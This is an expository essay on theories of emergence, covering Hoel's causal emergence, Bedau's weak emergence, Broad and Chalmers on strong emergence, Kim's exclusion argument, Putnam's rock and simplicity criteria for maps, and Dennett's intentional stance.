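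Hoel is right that causal emergence no longer depends on giving states equal weight at each level. With the two groups of four, equal weights on the states give equal weights on the groups, and CP still triples. In the original example, equal weights on the eight states give the groups weights of 7/8 and 1/8, and CP still rises from 0.18 to 0.54.

But in both examples the two descriptions carry the same number of bits when the weights match. CP rises because we divide those bits by log₂ n, which is 3 for eight states and 1 for two groups. If we use equal weights instead of long-run frequencies, CP is the efficiency ratio from the discussion of closure. A coarse description can be more efficient in this sense without containing any causal information that the detailed one lacks.

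Causal Emergence 2.0 handles the problem of ambiguous groupings better. Hoel starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps in both descriptions, and discards any grouping whose predictions differ from those of the detailed chain. This excludes the group of states 1 to 7 in the modified example but allows the group of 7 and 8. In effect, a grouping must first satisfy closure, and it then counts as new if it raises CP. The groups A and B in the four-state chain satisfy closure but don't count as new, because their CP is lower than the full chain's.

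The newer version also lets a higher level contribute alongside its parts instead of replacing them. In the first version, only the description with the highest EI counted, which sometimes excluded even the microscale. Hoel now starts with the CP of the microscale, groups the states step by step, and counts whatever CP each coarser description adds. A system whose gains are spread over many steps has high "emergent complexity", which Hoel measures by the entropy of the gains.

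### Designing a system's levels

States can usually be grouped step by step in many ways, and Hoel's 2025 method followed only one. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) considers all of them. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, including leaving every state separate. For each grouping, Jansma and Hoel calculate CP and subtract the highest CP of any finer grouping from which it can be formed. Only groupings with a positive remainder belong to the system's "emergent hierarchy".

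One of Jansma and Hoel's examples has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks where the system ends up. Only five of the 52 possible groupings add anything, and the one that separates source, cycle and sinks adds the most. They also grew networks of 40 states in which new states attach preferentially to well-connected ones. When this preference was weak, most of the gains lay close to the microscale, and when it was strong, they lay close to the coarsest descriptions. Emergent complexity peaked when the preference was moderate.

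They can also design a system with exactly one emergent macroscale by building it from cycles. In one example, eight states form two cycles of four, and at each step the system advances with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. The eight-state chain has a CP of 0.76. Grouping neighbouring states in pairs lowers this to 0.51, but grouping each whole cycle into one state raises it to 1, because the system never leaves its cycle.

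The old and new theories also give opposite results for this example. The detailed chain has an EI of 2.28 bits and the two-cycle description has an EI of 1 bit, so the grouping is a loss under the old theory. The grouped description omits the system's movement around the cycle and keeps only which cycle it is in. That never changes, so, as with the parity in rule 150, it is hard to see why this description should have the strongest causes.

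Jansma and Hoel overstate their case when they write that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply to the new theory. They dropped the check for consistency between levels, reporting without published data that it made no significant difference to their results. Without that check, the ambiguous grouping in the modified eight-state chain returns. Its CP is 0.69, the same as the unambiguous alternative's and well above the detailed chain's 0.27.

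The review *Emergence* reports that Klein and colleagues applied Hoel's earlier measures to protein networks from more than 1,800 species and found that causal emergence was generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. Jansma and Hoel suggest that human freedom requires the scale of psychology to add significantly to the causal workings of the brain and body. Testing this with their method would require the probability of every transition between brain states under intervention. No one has these probabilities, and the largest system Jansma and Hoel analysed had 40 states.

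## Levels that cannot be derived from below

None of the criteria discussed so far requires that a higher level be impossible to derive from a lower one. Physicists can derive a magnet's behaviour from its spins, and Hoel calculates the strength of macroscopic causes from the transition probabilities of microstates. In an older tradition, whether a level is new depends on how hard it is to derive from the one below. In the mildest version, the macroscopic facts follow from the microscopic ones only through a long derivation, and in the strictest they do not follow at all.

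### Derivable only by simulation

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a macrostate weakly emergent if we can derive it from the system's microscopic rule, starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step. His definition is narrower than the usual one, which covers any novel level whose facts follow in principle from the level below.

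Some systems have shortcuts that give a later state without working through every step. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* describes a rule called Spreading Life, which uses the same grid as the Game of Life. A cell turns on if at least one neighbour is on, and it never turns off again. A single "on" cell grows into a square, so after t ticks (2t + 1)² cells are on. After 1,000 ticks, that is 4,004,001 cells. The steady path of a lone glider in the Game of Life has a shortcut too.

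It is much harder to tell whether a random starting pattern will produce a glider. Of two random patterns that Bedau shows, one was forming a glider by tick 26, while the other still had none at tick 115. In general, we have to run the pattern to find out. The R pentomino, which has only five cells, grows wildly and produces gliders, and it stops growing only after 1,103 ticks. When Bedau was writing, no one knew of a quicker way to discover this.

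Bedau argues that these limits are not merely human, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the same steps. *Weak Emergence* is therefore about which derivations exist, not which ones people have found. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, however, the philosopher Jessica Wilson and some others think that Bedau's definition can describe only a limit on knowledge.

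It is also hard to show that no shortcut exists. Bedau points out that the Game of Life can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can determine for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. But this does not rule out a shortcut for any particular pattern, such as the R pentomino, so most claims of weak emergence are provisional.

Underivability is a poor guide to levels in any case. Bedau compares two patterns that each emit six evenly spaced gliders. One is a glider gun, which emits another glider every 46 ticks, and the other is an irregular heap of cells that happens to emit six. Both streams follow from the rule cell by cell, but only the gun gives us a reason to expect a seventh glider. Bedau attributes objective macroscopic structure only to cases like the gun, where many different microscopic arrangements would have produced the same result. A lone glider meets this requirement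 of regularity even though it is easy to derive. Conversely, an undecidable system can still be predictable at a higher level, as in the earlier examples of cellular automata with predictable coarse versions.

### Salt and consciousness

The philosopher C. D. Broad made a stronger claim in 1925. He held that nobody could deduce the properties of salt from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine in isolation and in other compounds (quoted in *Emergence's Collapse Problem*). He was arguing against what he called "pure mechanism". Bishop gives its main assumptions in *The Physics of Emergence*: there is one kind of matter, particles influence each other in pairs according to one law, and the behaviour of any whole follows from those pairs by one rule.

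Quantum mechanics appeared in the same year. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the remaining difficulty was solving the equations. Quantum mechanics isn't quite pure mechanism, because its particles generally don't have separate states. But the same laws cover sodium alone and sodium in salt, so chemists don't need a special law for salt. Broad's example was a testable scientific claim, and the evidence overturned it.

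The philosopher Elanor Taylor raises a problem for every claim of this kind. Suppose our list of sodium's properties includes its tendency to form a white, soluble crystal when it combines with chlorine. The properties of salt then follow from those of its parts, and the emergence "collapses". Yet it seems arbitrary to leave this tendency off the list. Broad's wording suggests including only what chemists could learn without ever making salt, but then whether salt's properties are emergent depends on which experiments we allow.

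In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". He applies this idea to consciousness. Someone who knew everything about how the brain processes light of different wavelengths might still not know what red looks like. By contrast, a complete account of how salt's atoms behave in water would fully explain its solubility.

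The view that some levels cannot be derived from below rests on an apparent gap in what we could deduce, not on a measurement. Bedau accepts that consciousness has not yet been explained from below, but notes that this may only reflect our ignorance. A convincing case would need an argument that no future theory could close the gap, and such arguments depend heavily on what we find conceivable now.

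Being unable to deduce a higher level from a lower one also doesn't show that the higher level affects anything. In *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes start from the theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A similar result holds for the Game of Life. However many sound axioms we write down, some patterns will never settle even though we can't prove it from those axioms. Yet every cell in such a pattern obeys the ordinary rule, and nothing at a higher level changes what it does. *Emergence's Collapse Problem* reports that Wilson defines strong emergence by causal powers for the related reason that deduction can also fail where nobody suspects anything non-physical.

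### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim doubted that a higher level could have causal powers of its own. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, reconstructs Kim's argument from six premises. They cannot all be true, and each has prominent opponents:

| Premise | View that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Higher-level features depend on physical features present at the same time | Substance dualism: the mind is a separate substance |
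| Both kinds of feature are real | Eliminativism: the higher-level features do not exist |
| Higher-level features have effects | Epiphenomenalism: they exist but do nothing |
| They are distinct from the physical features they depend on | Reductive physicalism, Kim's own view: they are identical |
| Every physical effect has a sufficient, purely physical cause | Strong emergentism |
| Apart from rare coincidences, no effect has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time | Weak emergentism |

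Suppose your thirst makes you reach for a glass of water. Thirst depends on a state of your brain. The movement of your arm is a physical effect, so it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably that brain state. If thirst is distinct from the brain state and also causes the movement, then the movement has two sufficient causes, like the breaking of a window that two rocks hit at the same moment. This would happen every time anyone acted on thirst, which is too often to be a coincidence.

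The argument is similar if thirst causes another mental state, such as a desire for water. That desire depends on a second brain state, and the first brain state causes the second. The first brain state therefore already brings about the desire, and thirst again seems to play no causal role.

Philosophers call the fifth premise physical causal closure. It is about what causes physical events, and is different from the closure of a coarse description, which is about whether macrostates predict one another. The argument is not specific to minds, so if it is sound, it applies equally to waves and traffic jams, and causes exist only at the lowest level.

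### Ways to keep higher-level causes

Wilson holds that only two replies keep higher-level features real, dependent on their physical base, distinct from it and causally effective. One, strong emergence, gives the higher-level feature at least one power that its base lacks, which means giving up physical causal closure.

The other reply is that a higher-level feature can have some, but not all, of its base's powers. Thirst and the brain state beneath it can both move your arm towards the glass, but the brain state has further powers, such as producing a particular reading on an electrode. Thirst is distinct from the brain state because it lacks those further powers. When your arm moves, a single power that belongs to both is at work, whereas two rocks would each contribute their own.

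This fits well with coarse-graining because, as Wilson notes, higher-level features typically leave out details, such as the spins of particles, that are needed to apply physical laws. The drawback is that thirst does nothing the brain state doesn't also do, which will disappoint anyone who wanted an additional cause. The subset condition also seems too easy to meet. If a detector responded to whether the number of molecules in half a box is even or odd, that feature would have some but not all of the microstate's powers, yet it would be useless as a level.

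Interventionists, whose account of causation Hoel also uses, reply that thirst causes the movement because changing whether you are thirsty would change whether you reach. If your neurons had been in a slightly different state that also made you thirsty, you would still have reached. The movement therefore depends on your thirst and not on the exact state of your neurons, even though that state is sufficient for it.

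Bedau uses the same kind of comparison to defend higher-level explanations. A transit strike puts so many cars on the road that there is a traffic jam and everyone is late for work. We could trace the history of every car that blocked another, but this would obscure the fact that different cars would have made everyone just as late.

Experimenters usually test a cause by holding other possible causes fixed, but nobody can remove your thirst while keeping your brain state exactly the same, since thirst supervenes on it. Interventionists can answer that the rule is meant for separate causes, not for two descriptions of one system. This is reasonable, but someone who shares Kim's worry can reply that a cause has to produce its effect, and that it isn't enough for the effect to depend on it. The disagreement is largely about what "cause" means.

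Downward causation, in which a whole affects its own parts, looks even more puzzling. Bedau's example is a cell that lies in the path of a glider gun. Each passing glider turns the cell on for four ticks, and the cell then stays off for 42 until the next one arrives. The gun causes this rhythm, but it doesn't alter the cells that make it up at that same moment, so the causation isn't circular. The gun also doesn't compete with those cells as a cause, because its effect is their combined effect over time. Every cell follows the usual rule throughout. Downward causation of this sort is unproblematic, but it gives us no reason to believe in powers that the cells lack.

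### Electrons inside the brain

Strong emergentists must claim that physical causes are insufficient somewhere, which conflicts with physics. A brain consists of electrons, quarks and other particles that quantum field theory describes very accurately. Carroll and Parola point out that the theory predicts how any arrangement of these particles will develop, including a brain. If consciousness had a new power to move matter, these predictions would be wrong for electrons inside brains, and it would be natural to conclude that the microscopic theory had been mistaken or incomplete all along.

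Carroll and Parola nevertheless describe a form that strong emergence could take, which they call augmented emergence. If aᵢ is the state of one part, such as an electron, its rule would be

aᵢ(t + Δt) = E_self(aᵢ) + E_int(aᵢ, nearby parts) + σᵢ(a) · E_aug(aᵢ, other parts, b).

The first two terms are ordinary physics and describe how the part behaves alone and how its neighbours affect it. The third term includes a new variable, b, that the microstate does not determine, and a filter, σᵢ, that depends on the state a of the whole system. The filter is zero when only a few particles interact, so experiments at particle accelerators would never reveal the third term. It is non-zero in special arrangements, perhaps those of a living brain.

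Carroll and Parola contrast this with a version that has the filter but not b. In that version, electrons would still behave unexpectedly in brains, but the microstate would determine everything that happened. They count this as weak emergence because a corrected microscopic theory would cover it.

In an imaginary version of the Game of Life, for example, the usual rule sometimes fails in patterns of more than a million cells. If the failures depend only on how the cells are arranged, a longer rule about cells will predict them. The game is augmented only when some further variable can make two identical grids develop differently, because then no rule about cells alone will be enough.

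This classification has an awkward consequence. Wilson requires strongly emergent features to supervene on their base as a matter of natural law, so the same base must always come with some matching higher-level feature. In Carroll and Parola's augmented case, however, one microstate can go with several macrostates. A special law for salt of the kind Broad had in mind would fit Carroll and Parola's weaker version better, since the arrangement of the atoms would determine what happened. Whether we call the salt case strong then depends on whether we count the special law as part of the microscopic theory, which is Taylor's problem again.

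Defenders of strong emergence have several answers. Physicists have tested their equations mostly on small numbers of particles, so applying them to brains is an inference, and Carroll and Parola accept that the inference could conceivably fail. According to a description that Wilson quotes, the early emergentists believed that some structures generate forces that no pair of particles generates. Such forces would be compatible with Newton's F = ma, which relates the total force on a body to its acceleration but doesn't specify which forces exist. Bishop distinguishes laws that govern everything that happens from laws that only constrain it. If physical laws only constrain what happens, other factors could help determine it.

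These answers show that strong emergence is coherent, but not that it occurs. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to suspect a third term and many reasons to doubt it. A full theory would have to avoid runaway instabilities and respect conservation laws, or break them only by amounts too small for past experiments to detect. Wilson is more sympathetic but thinks most existing arguments for strong emergence fail, with the argument from free will as the exception.

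Direct evidence for augmented emergence would be a particle or molecule in brain tissue that departs from the known equations only when the tissue is organised in a certain way. Nobody can calculate what a whole brain should do, so experimenters would have to compare how something small, such as a single ion channel, behaves in a working brain and in a dish. Even a clear anomaly would not establish augmented emergence, because an undiscovered microscopic variable could have the same effect. The test would not apply to Chalmers's kind of strong emergence if that concerns only what experience is like. But if experience never changes what any particle does, it is hard to see how it could cause an action such as reaching for a glass.

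### Levin's non-physical patterns

In *Ingressing Minds* (2026), the biologist Michael Levin proposes a more radical view, that patterns from a non-physical space shape organisms, machines and hybrids of the two. On this view, some of the patterns are fixed mathematical truths and others are kinds of minds, and a mind relates to its body as mathematical facts relate to physics. In *Symposium on the Platonic Space* (2025), Levin hoped to go "beyond 'emergence'" in explaining where novel patterns come from.

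Levin (2026) starts with mathematics in *A short argument on Platonic Space*. Physicists can't find the distribution of prime numbers by experiment, and no change to the constants of nature at the Big Bang would have altered it. Levin concludes that such facts are not physical and that people discover them. They also matter to living things, because evolution can exploit them without having to create them.

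Levin came to public attention through experiments on flatworms and human cells. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) describes flatworms that grew two heads after a chemical treatment. When Levin cut them up, each piece grew into another two-headed worm, and later generations did the same until a different chemical reversed the change. Human cells formed small swimming clusters that began to repair damaged neural tissue. Natural selection never shaped these clusters as independent creatures, so Levin asks where their abilities come from.

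Sara Walker, a physicist and astrobiologist who has worked with Levin, offers a biological explanation. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language *Разум существует за пределами материи*, she suggests that unusual conditions switch on genes that cells inherited from distant ancestors, and that new combinations of active genes then produce new behaviour.

Levin also appeals to a simple sorting program. When the researchers prevented some numbers from moving, the program sometimes undid some of its sorting before getting closer to the goal, although nobody had written that strategy into it. Levin compares this to giving up an immediate gain for a later one. Walker answers that simple instructions can have unexpected results when a program repeats them many times. This seems right, because anyone can derive the detour by running the code. The detour is at most weakly emergent in Bedau's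 sense, and the programmers' surprise is not evidence that it came from an outside source.

Levin says that the proposal is testable and can also drive new research. That may be true, but an idea can inspire good experiments without being correct. The flatworm experiments would have had the same results if cells and their electrical signals were the entire explanation. To test the proposal, Levin would need a case where it predicts a different result from the best physical and biological account.

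In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin argues that the patterns count as causes under Pearl's test, by which A causes B if changing A would have changed B. But Levin also says that nothing could change a mathematical truth, so it is unclear what changing one would mean. The more active patterns might be changeable, but Levin would then have to explain how an experimenter could change one without changing the cells or their surroundings.

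### Why most scientists accept derivation

Chalmers observes that scientists usually use "emergence" in the weak sense, and philosophers more often in the strong sense. One reason is that scientists can do little with the claim that something cannot be derived even in principle. Bedau writes that strong emergence "starts where scientific explanation ends". In 1997 he complained that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, most of them about 25 years old.

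Scientists also have good reasons to care about higher levels that can be fully derived from below. Bishop recounts that Einstein thought a scientific description of everything was conceivable but useless, "as if a Beethoven symphony were presented as a graph of air pressure". Anderson wrote in 2011 that he had been a reductionist in 1972 too. He said higher-level concepts matter because they compress an enormous calculation into ideas a person can grasp. Franklin and Robertson go further and count some reducible things as real.

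A model of evolution by the physicist Norman Packard shows that it matters little in practice whether a pattern can be derived from below. Simulated creatures search for food, and their genes determine how they respond to their surroundings. In a version that Bedau describes, each creature also has a gene for its own mutation rate. Over many generations, these rates tended to fall to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, where the population was fittest. When the experimenters scrambled every creature's behavioural genes in one run, mutation rates rose sharply while the population adapted again, then fell back. The program contains no rule for this pattern, and Bedau thinks that only a simulation could reveal it. If someone found a short derivation, the pattern would turn out never to have been weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, but biologists would have just as much reason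 to study it.

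## Whether the choice of variables is up to the observer

Every criterion so far except strong emergence tests a map from microstates to macrostates that someone has already chosen. If any map is allowed, almost any object has almost any higher level, and we learn nothing about the object by finding one.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem for one kind of higher level, the computation a physical system carries out. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. In 1988 Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple type. If he was right, anyone who thinks running the right program is enough to have a mind has to accept that rocks have minds.

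### How to find a program in a rock

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through Putnam's construction, which uses a finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

Putnam argued that a rock's exact microstate never repeats, because radiation from its changing surroundings always affects it. The sets of microstates it passes through in each minute from 12:00 to 12:07, labelled s₁ to s₇, therefore don't overlap. If we define A as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

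The same method works for any other automaton of this kind, such as one that counts down from 3 and stops:

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Alternating machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Countdown | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rock contributes only distinct states. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* notes that a list of whole numbers would work equally well. We could match step N of any program with the number N, but the match would only list the program's steps.

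### Fixed maps and interventions

Carroll and Parola require the map to stay the same over time, and Putnam's grouping of the rock's microstates meets that requirement. As Chalmers points out, Putnam uses times only to pick out the groups. After that, each microstate belongs to the same group at every moment, and the rock never returns to an earlier microstate.

The main weakness of Putnam's map is that it covers only the microstates the rock passed through. Chalmers requires that the system would move from any state that counts as A to one that counts as B, however it had reached the first state. If a cloud had cooled the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a microstate that counts as neither A nor B. The automaton may also have states that never came up. If C is one of them and the rule takes C to D, some possible states of the rock must count as C, and they must lead to states that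 count as D.

An experimenter who sets the system to a state must therefore get the successor that the rule specifies. Chalmers shows that a system can easily meet this requirement. Suppose the rock contains a clock that ticks reliably whatever happens outside, and a dial that stays where someone sets it. Write [i, j] for clock reading i and dial setting j. With the dial at 1, let [1, 1] count as A, [2, 1] as B, [3, 1] as A again, and so on. With the dial at 2, let [1, 2] count as C, [2, 2] as D, and so on through the states that follow. Whatever the clock and dial show, the next state is then the one the rule specifies. As long as the clock never runs out of readings, this works for every automaton without inputs, and Carroll and Parola's diagram commutes for every state of the clock and dial.

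Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each follows a fixed path from its starting state. Inputs make an arbitrary mapping harder to construct, but it is still possible if the device records all its inputs. For example, if a machine that always outputs 0 also has a dial and such a record, the same kind of mapping shows that it implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

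Chalmers solves this by dividing the automaton's state into parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rule specifies. An arbitrary map can still meet these conditions if every region records the previous state of all the regions, but those records grow very fast. With three regions they triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, which is more than any real rock could store.

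Chalmers considers it a flaw that his definition admits such a system even in principle. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, because computers with virtual memory store the same variable in different places at different times. Still, his definition shows that we can't find a complex computation in just any object.

### Simple maps

Another way to exclude the rock is to require a simple map. Millhouse, in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, defines an interpretation of a physical system as a pair of maps. One maps physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. The pair must preserve the truth of counterfactuals. Millhouse ranks rival interpretations by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces each one.

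The rock with the clock shows how this helps. For the alternating machine, the map is "odd readings are A, even readings are B". This is very short, and it seems right to say that a clock does alternate. If we want the rock to calculate the digits of π, one map that works is "run a program for π for i steps, where i is the clock reading, and report its state". But this map contains the whole program. When a laptop calculates π, the program is in the laptop, and the map only has to specify how voltages and memory locations correspond to the program's variables. We can learn a digit of π by looking at the laptop, but we would have to calculate it ourselves to read it from the rock.

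Simplicity therefore matters because a complicated map can itself do what we credit the system with doing. Kolmogorov complexity is an imperfect measure of simplicity because it depends somewhat on the programming language and, as Carroll and Parola note, can't be computed in general, although it can be approximated.

### Complicated maps that pay for themselves

Carroll and Parola use the same measure in nearly the opposite way. For them, a complicated map is a sign of novelty.

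They contrast the centre of mass with the glider in the Game of Life. One short formula gives the centre of mass of any set of particles:

R = Σ mᵢxᵢ / Σ mᵢ.

Carroll and Parola call emergence based on a compressible map "direct". They don't think anyone can define a glider much more briefly than by listing the states of its cells, so they class its emergence as "incompressible". Few arrangements of cells glide, and those that do are hard to foresee. Maps can be compressed to different degrees, and the degree is objective.

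On this view a long list makes a level more novel, whereas Millhouse thinks it makes an interpretation less credible. The two views are compatible if we also ask what we gain from the list. A glider has four shapes for each of its four directions of travel, and each shape fits into a square of nine cells. Sixteen pictures, or 144 bits, are therefore enough to recognise every glider on a grid of any size, at any time. That list is short, given that it lets us predict the gliders' paths.

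Even a very long list can be worthwhile. For the magnet whose spins settle into a particular jumble of ups and downs, defining the order parameter takes a list with one bit for every spin. At half the critical temperature, about 98 per cent of the spins match the list (or its reverse), so anyone who has the list can describe a snapshot of the magnet with about 0.14 bits per spin instead of one. After two snapshots, the list has saved more bits than it contains. The map from the rock to π never saves any bits, because the digits add no information about the rock beyond what the clock reading already gave.

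*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) defines emergence by savings of this kind. New levels appear at the degrees of complexity where a model shortens the overall description of the data. This definition is meant to be objective and doesn't mention an observer. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) also relies on compression but makes emergence relative to an agent, which must find, by observation, a concise and predictive model that it could not have derived from the microscopic rules alone. The two definitions differ less than they seem to, because a given model shortens the data by the same amount for everyone. Only whether an agent could have found or derived the model depends on the agent.

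### Better in a chosen respect

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, include the observer's choices in the definition itself. They represent each description of a system as a category, a collection of objects with arrows between them that can be joined end to end. A coarse-graining is a functor, a map that respects how the arrows join. It shows emergence relative to a chosen attribute if it meets three conditions:

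- It is admissible, meaning that it belongs to a class of maps allowed for the purpose at hand.
- It is non-trivial, so it does more than rename things.
- It improves the attribute, which means that the coarse description scores strictly better than the detailed one.

The attribute can be almost anything that allows a comparison. Hoel's effective information is one example, but the attribute need not involve time or causes. In Liu and Zhang's polygon examples, each figure has 81 vertices, and the map replaces every nine neighbouring vertices with their average position. The attribute combines the figure's distances from perfect rotational symmetry and from mirror symmetry, and both have to shrink.

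The network examples have 450 nodes in nine communities, and the map turns each community into a single node. Three measures have to rise in these examples: efficiency, which is higher when the paths between nodes are shorter; density, the share of possible links that exist; and clustering, how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other.

| System | Measure | Detailed | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
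| Fairly uniform polygon | Distance from rotational symmetry | 1.652 | 0.826 |
| | Distance from mirror symmetry | 0.546 | 0.076 |
| Less uniform polygon | Distance from rotational symmetry | 7.163 | 7.843 |
| | Distance from mirror symmetry | 0.531 | 0.042 |
| Loosely linked communities | Efficiency | 0.291 | 0.875 |
| | Density | 0.022 | 0.750 |
| | Clustering | 0.166 | 0.600 |
| Communities in a ring | Efficiency | 0.568 | 0.521 |
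| | Density | 0.321 | 0.250 |
| | Clustering | 0.766 | 0 |

The fairly uniform polygon and the loosely linked network qualify. The other two systems don't, although the maps discard just as much detail. The ring fails because each of its nine nodes has two neighbours that aren't linked to each other, so the clustering is zero.

These results show that coarse-graining does not automatically produce improvement. They don't show that emergence depends on the observer, as Liu and Zhang acknowledge, because each pair compares two systems under one kind of map. Testing that requires comparing different maps of one system. In Jansma and Hoel's chain of two four-state cycles, the CP score falls under one grouping and rises under another. The choice of attribute also matters, because the grouping that raises CP lowers effective information.

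Whether the less uniform polygon passes also depends on the attribute. It fails because Liu and Zhang require both distances to shrink, but it would pass if they considered only mirror symmetry. In the network example, "density" no longer refers to links between individuals once a community becomes one node, so the rise from 0.022 to 0.750 does not show that anyone is better connected. Liu and Zhang accept this and also warn that, without independent reasons for the attribute and the allowed maps, their criterion may mean only that "a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure".

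This warning is important because the triviality problem returns when we decide what counts as "admissible". Category theory doesn't rule out Putnam's groupings, so each field has to supply its own reasons for excluding them. The framework is useful for stating precisely what someone has chosen.

### Symmetries and languages

A system's dynamics can narrow the choice of variables. *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction* (Rosas, 2026) proves that symmetries in the dynamics give rise to several macroscopic levels, arranged according to the algebra of those symmetries.

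In the Ehrenfest gas, for example, molecules hop between two chambers under a rule that treats them all alike. Swapping two molecules before a step therefore gives the same probabilities as swapping them after it. This lets us group all arrangements that differ only by such swaps and describe each group by the number of molecules in each chamber. If we paint half the molecules red and allow swaps only between molecules of the same colour, we get a finer level with separate counts for the two colours. A smaller set of symmetries gives a more detailed level, and both levels are closed.

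Rosas also shows that the same symmetries shape the beliefs of an observer who sees only part of the system and updates by the rules of probability. These beliefs form a matching hierarchy of abstractions, and the observer can update them at one level without tracking the finer ones. If this is typical, the levels in observers' beliefs come from the system's dynamics and are not imposed at will.

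However, not all levels come from a symmetry of this kind. In the four-state chain from the discussion of closure, the groups A and B are perfectly closed, although no rearrangement of the four states leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. When a system has many symmetries, an observer still has to choose which of the resulting levels to use.

Scientists seem to need different mathematical languages at different scales. In *The Logic of Emergence*, Wolpert and Krakauer (2026) take this to be what emergence is. They use model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal languages relate to the structures they describe, and apply it to the emergence of genetics from chemistry, of psychology from neurobiology and of collective behaviour from the laws that govern individuals.

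They show that several partial orders can relate the same set of scientific fields. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked, but its rankings never form a circle. For example, we could rank fields by the size of the things they study or by which theories we can derive from which, and the two rankings may differ. The traditional ladder from physics up through chemistry and biology to psychology is therefore only one possible arrangement, which supports Robertson and Wilson's doubts about a single ordering of levels by scale.

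Wolpert and Krakauer also consider a relation that does allow circles, and show that under it all scientific fields may have to collapse into one. If two fields each stand in this relation to the other, it can't place either above the other. If a chain of such links connects every field and returns to its start, no levels remain. This result depends on the relation chosen, so it doesn't show that chemistry and psychology are really the same subject. But once someone has specified a relation, how it ranks the fields is a matter of logic.

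### What remains a choice

Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude his wall, but would leave the deeper problem that nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until someone treats it as one. He cites electrical gates in which 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits. Suppose a gate's output is 7 volts only if both its inputs are 7 volts. The gate computes "and" if 7 volts means 1, but "or" if 4 volts means 1. *Computation in Context* (2024) accepts that what a system computes depends on a labelling scheme, but denies that the answer is trivial once the scheme is fixed.

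Searle's argument threatens computation more than it threatens levels. A level needs a grouping of microstates and a rule for which group follows which, and neither requires the states to stand for digits. The gate's output depends on its inputs in the same way under both labellings. Chalmers accepts only weak observer-relativity. Most systems implement several automata at once, and an observer may choose which one to describe, but whether the system implements a particular automaton is objective.

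Once we fix the microscopic theory, the map to the coarse description and the attribute, we can calculate or measure whether the map is closed, how many bits it loses and whether it improves the attribute. Anyone who does this correctly will get the same answers. How much error to tolerate depends on the consequences of errors, and which attribute matters depends on what we want to explain or control. The set of allowed maps is also partly a choice, but not an arbitrary one, because we learn little about any system from a map that contains the whole computation.

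Searching for the best map removes some of the observer's freedom, but Liu and Zhang note that several maps may be equally good, and that the best may still score worse than the detailed description. Even a small system has a great many possible groupings, so one may look good by chance if we estimate the transition probabilities from limited data. Liu and Zhang therefore recommend justifying the attribute and the constraints before picking a favourable map, and checking the result on independent data. Someone who attributes goals to an animal or a machine could follow the same rule by stating in advance which behaviour the goals are supposed to predict.

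## Agency as a description that predicts behaviour

On one account, something is an agent if and only if describing it by its goals and choices predicts its behaviour and takes much less computation than tracking its parts. Goals and beliefs are then macro variables, which we can judge as we would temperature or pressure.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways to predict behaviour. From the physical stance, we use a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip, although the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able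 to learn, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do what best serves those wants.

In chess, we can predict a player's moves better by assuming that the player wants to win. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are sensible. If there are 36 legal moves and the player always picks one of six sensible ones, the assumption gives us log₂(36/6), or about 2.6 bits, of information per move, which is more than any practical study of the player's neurons would tell us.

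Dennett answers the objection that the stance works on everything by pointing out that it doesn't always add predictive power. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. But we already knew that, and chose the lectern's beliefs and desires to fit. The map from a rock to the digits of π has the same fault, because we have to compute the digits to construct the map.

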